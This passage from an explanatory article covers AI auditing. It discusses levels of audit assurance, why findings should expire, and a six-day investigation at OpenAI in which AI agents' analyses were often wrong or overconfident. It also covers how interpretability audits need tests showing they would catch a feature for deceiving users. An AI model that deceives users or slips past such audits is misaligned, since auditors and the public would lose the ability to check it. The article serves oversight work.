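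| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and a wider range of systems and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor with white-box access could still reach only the first level, for instance by examining activations from a model that the company says, without proof, is the deployed one. Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. They warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

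Turning access into findings is the harder problem. The agents in *AuditBench* sometimes overlooked what their tools had found, and people with deep access can have similar trouble. According to Mother Jones, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated much worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

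More time would help evaluators. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that they assess models continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. But a report on a model's internals is convincing only if it includes the tests that could have proved its findings wrong. If an auditor reports that a model has no feature for deceiving its users, readers need to know whether the same tools find such a feature in a model that does deceive users.
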